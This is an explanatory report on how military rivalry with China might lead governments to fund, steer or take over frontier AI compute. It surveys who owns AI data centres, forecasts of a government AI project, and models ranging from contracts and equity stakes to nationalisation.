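# How war and military rivalry shape AI development and state control of computing

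## Frontier compute and the ways a state can control it

Governments at war have often paid for new technology, directed its developers' work, and occasionally taken over their factories. They could do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI models are produced at a small number of very large computing sites, most of them privately owned, and a government that wanted to speed up or take charge of the work would have to start with those sites.

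Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, and it depends on chips, data centres and electricity. Frontier compute is the small part of that capacity in the few clusters of chips large enough to train a frontier model.

### Why training needs so many chips in one place

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, chips pass text, images and other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Training a frontier model repeats this process for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Inference can be split into millions of small jobs that different sites handle separately, whereas training is a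 single calculation in which the chips must constantly exchange results. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training.

Some arithmetic gives the scale. The H100, a chip from the American designer Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and analysts use it as a unit, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" by their peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of the peak; Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume 40 per cent of it. The number of chips a run needs is then

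operations ÷ (seconds available × 0.4 × 10^15).

A single chip would take nearly 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, a round number chosen for illustration. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

Those chips have to combine their adjustments to the weights repeatedly, and slow links between them leave expensive hardware idle, so companies prefer a single campus with short, fast connections. Engineers can divide a run among several sites, but the links cost more and the engineering is harder. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity shortages to push companies toward using several sites.

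The largest clusters have grown very fast. In January 2019 the leading system with the most chips was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648. According to Pilz and colleagues, by March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (since absorbed into SpaceX) built in Memphis. Colossus had 200,000 chips, with hardware costing about $7 billion, and needed 300 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as 250,000 American households. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, now ranks Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The campus serves the AI developer Anthropic, and its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 MW, compared with an average of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego. These are estimates, and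 about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

One training run does not necessarily fill such a site. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company systems had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs of the day, not counting the experiments that precede a run. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government that took over a frontier site would therefore also take over research operations and a service used by the public. Future runs may be too big for any one of today's sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.4 million at the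 most powerful site it expected in 2026.

### What limits a site

The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which moves data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy.

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the tightest limit on leading AI systems. If the trends they measured continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9,000 MW, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and money were attainable but doubted that enough power would be available. Growth has not slowed so far. The power needs of the leading systems in their data doubled about once a year between 2019 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months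 since mid-2024, though the two series do not measure quite the same thing.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 per cent to the power need at the big cloud companies' sites and 40 per cent elsewhere. The newest equipment also needs liquid cooling, and Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, point out that older data centres may need major upgrades before they can take it. A ministry with spare server halls therefore does not necessarily have spare frontier compute.

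The network inside the site has to be fast enough for the chips, and security has to cover both the model weights and the buildings. Clancy and Naugle compare AI capacity with air power, which depends on airfields that an enemy can find and hit, and they cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. Their model of national AI capacity is a diagram of proposed causes that has not yet been simulated. In the model, a country gains nothing from more chips once it runs out of power or water for them, and each of these inputs takes a different amount of time to expand. The input that takes longest to expand would therefore limit how quickly wartime funding could increase AI capacity.

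### Who holds frontier compute now

Companies' share of the total performance of known AI supercomputers rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. Systems with mixed ownership account for the rest. These figures come from Pilz and colleagues, who gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers, counting any system with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The performance of the best government and university machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the best company machines.

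The United States hosted about 75 per cent of the dataset's computing performance in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity, so one large addition could change any of these shares. Companies' real share of ownership is probably higher than the dataset shows, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

Newer estimates count chips by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Governments outside China have no separate category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and would fall under "Other", so these data do not update the 15 per cent figure.

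The companies that use AI compute often don't own it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, so a state that wanted to control OpenAI's compute would have to deal with Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud providers as well as OpenAI. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to rank social media posts, select advertisements or serve other cloud customers, and a government might find that part easier to redirect in an emergency.

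Ownership does not show where chips are located, since American companies commonly build abroad. In Epoch AI's ownership data, "Chinese" means owned by companies based in China, which need not be state-owned, and the data exclude smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a secondary source, uses those data to derive a Chinese share of about 11 per cent, measured by power. This figure and the earlier 15 per cent do not show a decline, because the earlier one measured performance by location in a partial sample. The gap is clearer between individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

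The companies' lead rests on spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, an analyst's running tally, collected the 2026 plans of the four largest American spenders:

| Company | Plan as of January 2026 | Plan as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
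| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same current figures for Amazon and Microsoft. Lists of this kind usually call all four companies cloud companies, although Meta has no public cloud business, as IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* notes. The figures cover each company's worldwide spending on long-lived assets, including data centres outside the United States and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that most of its spending would go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. The companies cannot fund these sums from their own income indefinitely. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free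 cash flow, meaning that capital spending exceeded the cash their operations brought in.

### Degrees of state control

A government can obtain compute without owning it. It has the least control when it is only a customer. In December 2022 the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the administration now calls the Department of War) awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. It pays for the services it orders, and the suppliers still decide what to build and whom else to serve.

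Reserving capacity gives the buyer more control, because it guarantees a fixed amount of hardware regardless of demand from other customers. For example, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A defence ministry could sign a similar lease if it had the money and the owner were willing.

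A state can gain some control over private data centres by leasing them land. In 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its sites, including the Oak Ridge reservation, for private AI data centres. The company owns the machines, but the government can include conditions on security, power supply or access in the lease.

A state can use the law to direct a company without its consent. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president give defence orders priority over a company's other business and allocate materials. President Trump invoked it in March 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. How far such a law would apply to AI models is disputed.

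Full ownership is the strongest form of state control. The US government owns El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In March 2025, El Capitan was the largest known public AI supercomputer, with 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus. A state can also acquire compute by nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to the state.

The order runs from the weakest legal hold to the strongest, but the amount of compute within reach does not rise with it. A government has complete control of the machines it owns, but these are now a small part of the total and age quickly. A legal power to direct companies could cover far more capacity, but the government would still depend on the companies' engineers to make it work. Many writers therefore expect governments to stay in the middle of the range and use contracts, orders, licences or equity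 stakes while the companies remain private. Some call this soft nationalisation, though "steering without ownership" is more exact. A government AI project, by contrast, is a state-led programme that concentrates frontier development in one effort, which it could do with or without buying the companies.

States can also keep compute from a rival. So far they have done this mainly through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. American controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment and memory for making them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth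 memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China also has sources of compute besides Huawei. Chinese companies hold chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, and trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. A state can also use air strikes or sabotage to remove capacity a rival already has, whereas export controls mostly slow its growth.

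### Four things a war can do to a technology

People who say that war "accelerates" technology may mean any of four things. War may lead to a new invention, speed the development of an existing idea, increase production of something that already works, or move people and factories from one purpose to another without adding to the total effort.

Penicillin shows how easily these effects of war can be confused. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect on bacteria in London in 1928, eleven years before the Second World War. A team at Oxford turned it into a usable drug around 1940, and American firms with government backing then raised output from enough for a handful of patients to enough for the Allied armies in 1944. The war accounts for most of the production, some of the development and none of the discovery. The cavity magnetron, which produces powerful microwaves, is closer to a wartime invention.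 Two physicists at Birmingham built it for radar in early 1940, though engineers elsewhere had made earlier versions. The war also redirected American car makers, who stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft.

In AI, a new invention might be a training method that produces a better model with the same chips. Faster development would mean using known methods to build the next, larger model a year sooner. Larger production would mean more chips, power stations and data centres, or more copies of existing models at work. A change of direction would move researchers and chips from office software and chatbots to intelligence analysis, cyber operations or targeting. Each claim needs its own evidence. A rise in defence spending on AI, for example, may show larger production or a new direction, but it is weak evidence of invention. The effects can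 also conflict while chips are scarce. If a defence ministry took half of a developer's computing capacity so that its own analysts could use existing models, it would increase the military use of AI but delay the next model.

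## The view that rivalry will end in a government AI project

Some writers think rivalry with China will lead the US government to take charge of frontier AI development, as it took charge of developing the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this view in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. He thinks the alternatives are worse, but he mainly argues that the project will happen whether people like it or not.

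Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he built a $1.5 billion hedge fund on the essays' thesis. The fund's size shows that investors take his view of AI seriously, but it is not evidence for his forecast about the government.

### How the project would come about

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond to AI as it did to Covid-19 in spring 2020, when officials played down the threat for weeks and then, within a few more weeks, Congress voted to spend more than 10 per cent of GDP. In his scenario, models keep improving until scientists, executives and officials agree that superintelligence is close. Along the way, something frightens them, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons, AI hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery of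 Chinese spies inside a leading developer. The scenario does not require a war. The mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027, a few hundred researchers move to a secure location, and the government project builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

The companies might well stay in private hands. Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, perhaps through defence contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. He puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he writes that the developers will voluntarily merge. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and companies could later sell civilian versions, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology in the 707 airliner.

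In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* put a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its 32 recommendations. The programme would race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defines as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. The executive branch would gain authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the rules of the Defense Production Act. Neither measure would merge companies or transfer their ownership, so the specific measures are milder than the programme's name suggests. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission stressed partnership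 with business and offered no specific funding plan.

Five months later, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI published the most detailed design, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and data-centre builders. They think officials will recognise the need for a project suddenly, if at all, and that much of the security work has to start years earlier.

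### The argument and its weak points

These writers do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Advanced AI will give the state that has it first a decisive military advantage.
2. Companies cannot protect model weights from a hostile state.
3. A crisis will supply the political will to act.
4. Only the state can concentrate enough compute and security.
5. The state will therefore take charge of frontier development.

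**Military advantage.** According to the chapter summaries published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), superintelligence will provide "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. This would require AI to improve very quickly and factories to turn its designs into weapons before a rival caught up. If either step takes years, the rival has time to copy the work or find a counter to it. The rival may also attack first. Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked agreed the United States could not hide the energy use of a superintelligence cluster. They conclude that China would know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. The project could therefore endanger the lead it was meant to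 protect (see "The view that a military race for AI defeats itself").

Harris and Harris say that all the leading American AI developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party, and that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing leading model weights. The public cases they cite include a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. These cases show real attempts and some successes, but neither involved the theft of frontier weights. Readers cannot check the insiders' claim because the sources are anonymous and the published text has long redactions.

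Harris and Harris give more concrete evidence on sabotage. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, who described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that would disable a $2 billion site. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Sabotage also makes theft easier, since a developer that loses its secure site mid-race must either stop work or move the model somewhere less secure. Several teams have tentatively concluded that existing data centres cannot be made secure enough. Harris and Harris therefore want a new campus far from cities and a counterintelligence team that both guards the site and acts against adversaries.

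This evidence is a more direct argument for better security than for a takeover. Protection against the cheap attack costs a few hundred thousand dollars by the same account, so an owner could pay for it or a regulator could require it. Other weaknesses would remain under state ownership. A ministry would face the same shortage of transformers without Chinese parts, and one Taiwanese firm would still make 70 per cent of the chips that monitor and manage servers. State secrecy can also fail, as it did when Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb from inside the Manhattan Project. The premise is most convincing on counterintelligence, where the government has information and powers that no company has, though it could use them on behalf of a private developer. The relevant evidence is in "Computing that states already own, host or direct" and "What war does to data centres and chip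 supply".

**Political will.** Covid-19 showed that Congress can approve enormous sums within weeks. But the government paid private companies to develop and supply vaccines and left them private, so the example is a better precedent for a spending programme than for a state takeover. Officials frightened by AI might also decide to slow it down. Harris and Harris suspect that Congress would fund the whole project only after a demonstration resembling a weapon of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to build one with reasonable security. "Whether a government can compel AI companies in an emergency" covers how much the government could do without new legislation.

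The argument that rivalry will end in a government AI project is weakest on funding. Harris and Harris concede that the government would struggle to pay for the whole project. They put the big cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025 at $300 billion, almost 20 per cent of federal discretionary spending. The four largest spenders plan to spend more than twice that in 2026. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, each of which cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, or about $100 billion a year today. A government project on that scale would spend about a seventh of the four companies' combined planned spending for 2026.

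A state could make competitors pool their chips, researchers and methods. (Epoch AI's estimate of how large a pooled effort could become is in "Where frontier AI would be developed in wartime".) Even people who like the Manhattan Project comparison doubt that AI calls for a single laboratory. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an American general and a researcher at the think tank note that Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the commission's call in July 2025. They want the army to help build and guard the infrastructure, but argue that AI progress now comes from refining known methods and from access to chips, and that this requires a network of firms more than secluded groups of scientists.

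Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. They give the state strong reasons to control security and to decide who commands the most powerful systems, but it might do both by steering development without owning it. Aschenbrenner's phrase "some form" allows for this, since he would count a relationship like Boeing's with the Pentagon. The forecast is distinctive only if it means that frontier development will end up in one state-led programme. Adam Thierer rejects the inference altogether. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or government ownership, always with the same argument.

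### A state laboratory, a joint venture or a forced merger

In a state-run laboratory, the government would employ the researchers and own the machines. The case for this outcome depends on the strongest version of every premise. Private developers would have to be impossible to secure even under close supervision, and Congress would have to be frightened enough to replace private investment with public money. The government would also have to be good at running the laboratory. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, some of them government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because frontier AI changes too fast.

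Harris and Harris favour a joint venture, in which the companies would build the models under government supervision. They would have the Energy Department supervise the project, as it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear non-proliferation. Public money would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, preferably from funds that do not expire at the end of each fiscal year. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models and would receive the profits from any that the project could safely sell. The case for a joint venture depends mostly on the premise about theft, since companies have a reason to join if the state can offer protection they cannot buy. The government also needs less political will if the companies consent.

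A forced merger would make rival developers combine their staff, weights and chips, whoever owned the result. Executives and shareholders would resist, so it depends heavily on a crisis and on a legal power to overrule them. The combined effort would also have to make faster progress than several competing ones, or at least be easier to protect. In all three forms, the military advantage has to be large enough to justify the disruption.

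### Public ownership on democratic grounds

Someone can want the state to own AI companies without wanting it to win a race. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argued in October that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs when people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls ownership a question of sovereignty. He argues that the public cannot see inside the companies and so cannot tell whether their talk of extinction is an honest warning or a way to raise their value before they sell shares. He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic that, as he reads it, would have regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Some readers took the column for a proposal to bail out the owners.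 He replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies.

Ackerman and Aschenbrenner have very different politics, but both expect AI to become extremely powerful. Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and he trusts the courts, the Constitution and the habits of the armed forces to restrain the government. This argument depends on AI becoming as powerful as both men expect, but not on Chinese spying or on who can afford the chips.

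State ownership would not by itself put the public in control. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want independent approval of major decisions, protection for whistleblowers and an oversight team that talks directly to researchers, all set up before the project needs them. Ackerman's plan also has a legal problem, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property.

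Some versions of this view are milder. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim takes as his model the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company with wartime origins. During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to secure a chemical needed for explosives. Henry Ford bid for the site in 1921, but Congress turned him down, and the dam later became part of the TVA. Kim describes proposals for a larger government role in computing, electricity and data, for public holdings of non-voting shares in AI companies, and for "golden shares" that would let a government veto decisions when public safety was at risk.

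### The forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner gave enough dates to partly check his predictions. Besides the steps in *The Project*, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. The best account of recent events is Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report from early December.

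| Step | Expected | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key breakthroughs leak to China | By mid-2026 | Harris and Harris allege earlier thefts; public evidence does not settle it |
| A frightening demonstration | Before the project | Partly: unreleased Anthropic models found a new attack on encryption standards, but it needs impractical computing power |
| Sombre mood in Washington | 2026–27 | Alarm among company leaders; little action by the government |
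| Developers merge or form a joint venture | Late 2026 to 2028 | No; they still compete |
| Congress votes trillions for chips and power | Late 2026 to 2028 | No; companies pay for most of the construction |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign |

The alarm has so far led to calls for restraint. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block the training or release of models, and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. According to Ya Libnan, the accord the companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary, and no new law had followed. A power to block training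 would greatly extend state control without creating a government project.

The administration talks about a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American "global dominance", and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, though work on infrastructure, energy and procurement was still under way. The government has also moved a little toward ownership. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the government stakes in private firms. The New Atlantis thought Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, looked like a step toward a government AI project, but companies and investors fund it.

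Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast has not failed.

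## The view that companies will keep the frontier while the state buys or steers

Other writers expect private companies to keep building frontier AI however bad the rivalry with China becomes. They disagree about how much control the government will have. Some expect it to remain mainly a customer, while the companies decide what to build and when to release it. Others think it will gain real power over those decisions without owning the companies.

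### The state as a customer

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls nationalisation "very unlikely" because of its cost, the law, the government's lack of capacity, and American ideology. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars. Taking them without payment, as Ackerman proposes, would meet fierce legal and political opposition and could damage a stock market that depends heavily on AI. For decades, the federal government has had little interest or practice in running large industries. The main law available, the Defense Production Act, gives the government far less power than it would need to run a company.

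According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen also bases his opposition on organisational capacity. He argues that the strongest models exist because private companies built them, even in China, where the state has far more power over business. If he is right, American dislike of state ownership can't fully explain why private companies lead in AI.

Belfield's reasons count mainly against buying the companies, and he proposes something close to a government AI project himself. The United States and its allies would form a partnership with the companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads and allied governments share the cost. Washington would make most of the decisions, and its security agencies would guard the clusters. If a pilot went well, the partnership could absorb the remaining private projects, and chipmakers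 might eventually sell their best chips only to it, which would make the government much more than a customer. Belfield ranks this plan as the least feasible of the three he compares, and company projects as the most feasible but least secure.

In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer discusses what the government should do, without forecasting what it will do. He thinks state involvement would do damage. Officials would choose which firms and techniques to support, making it harder for newcomers to displace them, and companies would compete for political favour. The United States would lose the private investment and rivalry that gave it a technological lead. Officials with power over AI companies could also influence the political content of their models' answers. Thierer would address AI's risks through broad taxes and generally applicable rules. His proposals would leave the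 government mostly a buyer, though he doesn't describe that role.

One of Thierer's examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to reform the board, concluded that it protected the airlines, and he helped abolish it. This is good evidence about price controls in a settled industry but weaker evidence about frontier AI, where a main argument for state involvement is protection from foreign spies. Thierer's example of U.S. Steel is more relevant. The government obtained a "golden share" in the company in 2025 and has used it to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

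### Control without ownership

The fullest forecast of growing state control over private developers is *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis. In this account, the government adds controls one at a time as its security worries grow, and takes full ownership only as a last resort. The essay lists thirteen groups of powers, most of which have an American precedent. For example:

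| Power over AI companies | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Government staff permanently inside the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| A licence to develop advanced models | Approval of new drugs |
| A joint public-private management committee | War Industries Board, First World War |
| Government appointees as directors or executives | Mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
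| A government agency as sole distributor | Energy Department's management of uranium |
| A majority shareholding | General Motors, 2009 |

The essay illustrates its forecast with hypothetical scenarios, which don't test it. In one set in 2029, American intelligence learns that China has made breakthroughs in swarms of autonomous drones. The government requires AI developers to devote substantial resources to military work, demands security clearances for key staff, puts its own people on the companies' boards and issues permits for advanced chips, but it doesn't nationalise any of the companies. The government buys a company outright only in a scenario set in 2035, after a biotechnology start-up develops AI that can design viruses to attack particular ethnic groups.

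A reader's comment under the essay points out that governments inspect and sign contracts with companies in many industries, and nobody calls that nationalisation. The essay's main weakness is that its forecast covers everything from reporting rules to a buyout, which makes it hard to prove wrong. A stricter test is whether the state can make a developer do something it has refused to do, or stop it from doing something profitable.

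By that test, shares may give a government very little control. A later comment on *Soft Nationalization* distinguishes ownership from control. In 2025 the U.S. government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its golden share in U.S. Steel gives it a veto over some decisions without a comparable investment.

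These deals have multiplied. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* attributes that count to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, at least 14 of them in semiconductors, with total spending of about $30 billion. Analysts it cites say the legal authority for many of the deals is untested. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls the deals bids for control, distinguishing them from past bailouts.

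The deals that CBS News and Mint describe include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, but politicians and executives have proposed stakes in AI developers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the president speaking in June of a public "partnership" with AI companies. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5 per cent stake in each leading company for public funds. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public half stake in each of the largest companies and seats on their boards, according to the Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*. Of these proposals, only Sanders's would clearly give the government control.

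A power to block releases would give the state more control than a small shareholding would. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block releases. The accord the companies signed at the White House in September includes no such power. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose penalties.

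Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, expects the state to control the strategic uses of AI and leave the rest to the market. He argues that nuclear technology, space launch, telecommunications and encryption all came under government authority where national security was at stake, no matter who developed them. AI would likewise split into a commercial market and a classified one with its own data, rules and vetted staff. The government would rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It could copy one onto isolated computers, train it further on secret data and keep using it even if the developer changed its policy. Grogan concludes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that a government renting a closed model has no such guarantee (see "Whether a government can compel AI companies in an emergency").

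Encryption is an awkward example for Grogan because he concedes that the government lost the practical fight once strong encryption had spread. He also assumes that open models match the best closed ones and that frontier training no longer needs enormous budgets. The largest companies are still planning record spending, although much of it is for serving customers. If closed models stay ahead, a ministry that runs open ones will fully control a system that is behind the frontier, and will still need the companies for the best models.

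### Operation Warp Speed

Supporters of a partnership often propose copying an emergency programme. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, takes the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines as its model. Laye wants an AI system that does machine-learning research well enough to make ten years of progress in one. The government would define the goal and the tests for it, fund a few risky projects, coordinate compute and infrastructure, and protect the companies from foreign spies. Laye is "certain" that this would succeed within a year, but he gives no evidence for that timeline.

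Laye draws on a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, given the private sector's lead and the specialised talent involved. They also thought the companies' security was too weak to stop state spies. Laye claims the workshop confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but the judgement of eleven people is weak evidence for so firm a conclusion.

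Operation Warp Speed worked largely by removing commercial risk. The government paid for production lines and doses before regulators had approved the vaccines, and promised to buy the finished product. Pfizer accepted a purchase order but no US government money for development. A promise to buy would probably change an AI developer's plans less, because the developer already has customers and investors. The state could help more by speeding up permits and grid connections and by improving security.

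### Who owned the arsenal of democracy

*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a Hamiltonian Journal essay by the political science graduate Benson Pham, takes its model for AI from the industrial mobilisation that President Roosevelt called for in his "arsenal of democracy" radio address of December 1940. Roosevelt's administration signed contracts with manufacturers, guaranteed purchases, financed new plants, and put executives from General Motors and Sears in senior posts, but did not nationalise Detroit's factories. Pham proposes an AI consortium with a private-sector majority on its board and matching funds from companies and the government. It would coordinate permits, grid connections and shared compute, and fund research on testing and safety, but could not develop commercial products. Congress would have to renew it every five years.

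Pham's conclusion that the private sector "retains ownership" in such partnerships is wrong for many of the wartime plants, which he himself describes as government-owned and contractor-operated. Manufacturers did not want to pay for factories that might stand empty after the war, so the government paid for most of the new ones. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body founded in August 1940, owned many of them and leased them to companies. It owned the Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit, for example, which Ford ran. After the war the government sold many plants cheaply, often to the companies that had run them. U.S. Steel paid about $47.5 million for a steelworks at Geneva, Utah, that had cost the government about $200 million.

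During the war, the government left existing companies in private hands but owned much of the new capacity. The equivalent today would be for the government to own a data centre's building, power supply and chips, and to contract with a company such as Microsoft to run it. The national laboratories come closest to this, since contractors run most of them for the Energy Department. The private data centres planned for federal land reverse the wartime arrangement, because companies would own the facilities and the government would provide the land.

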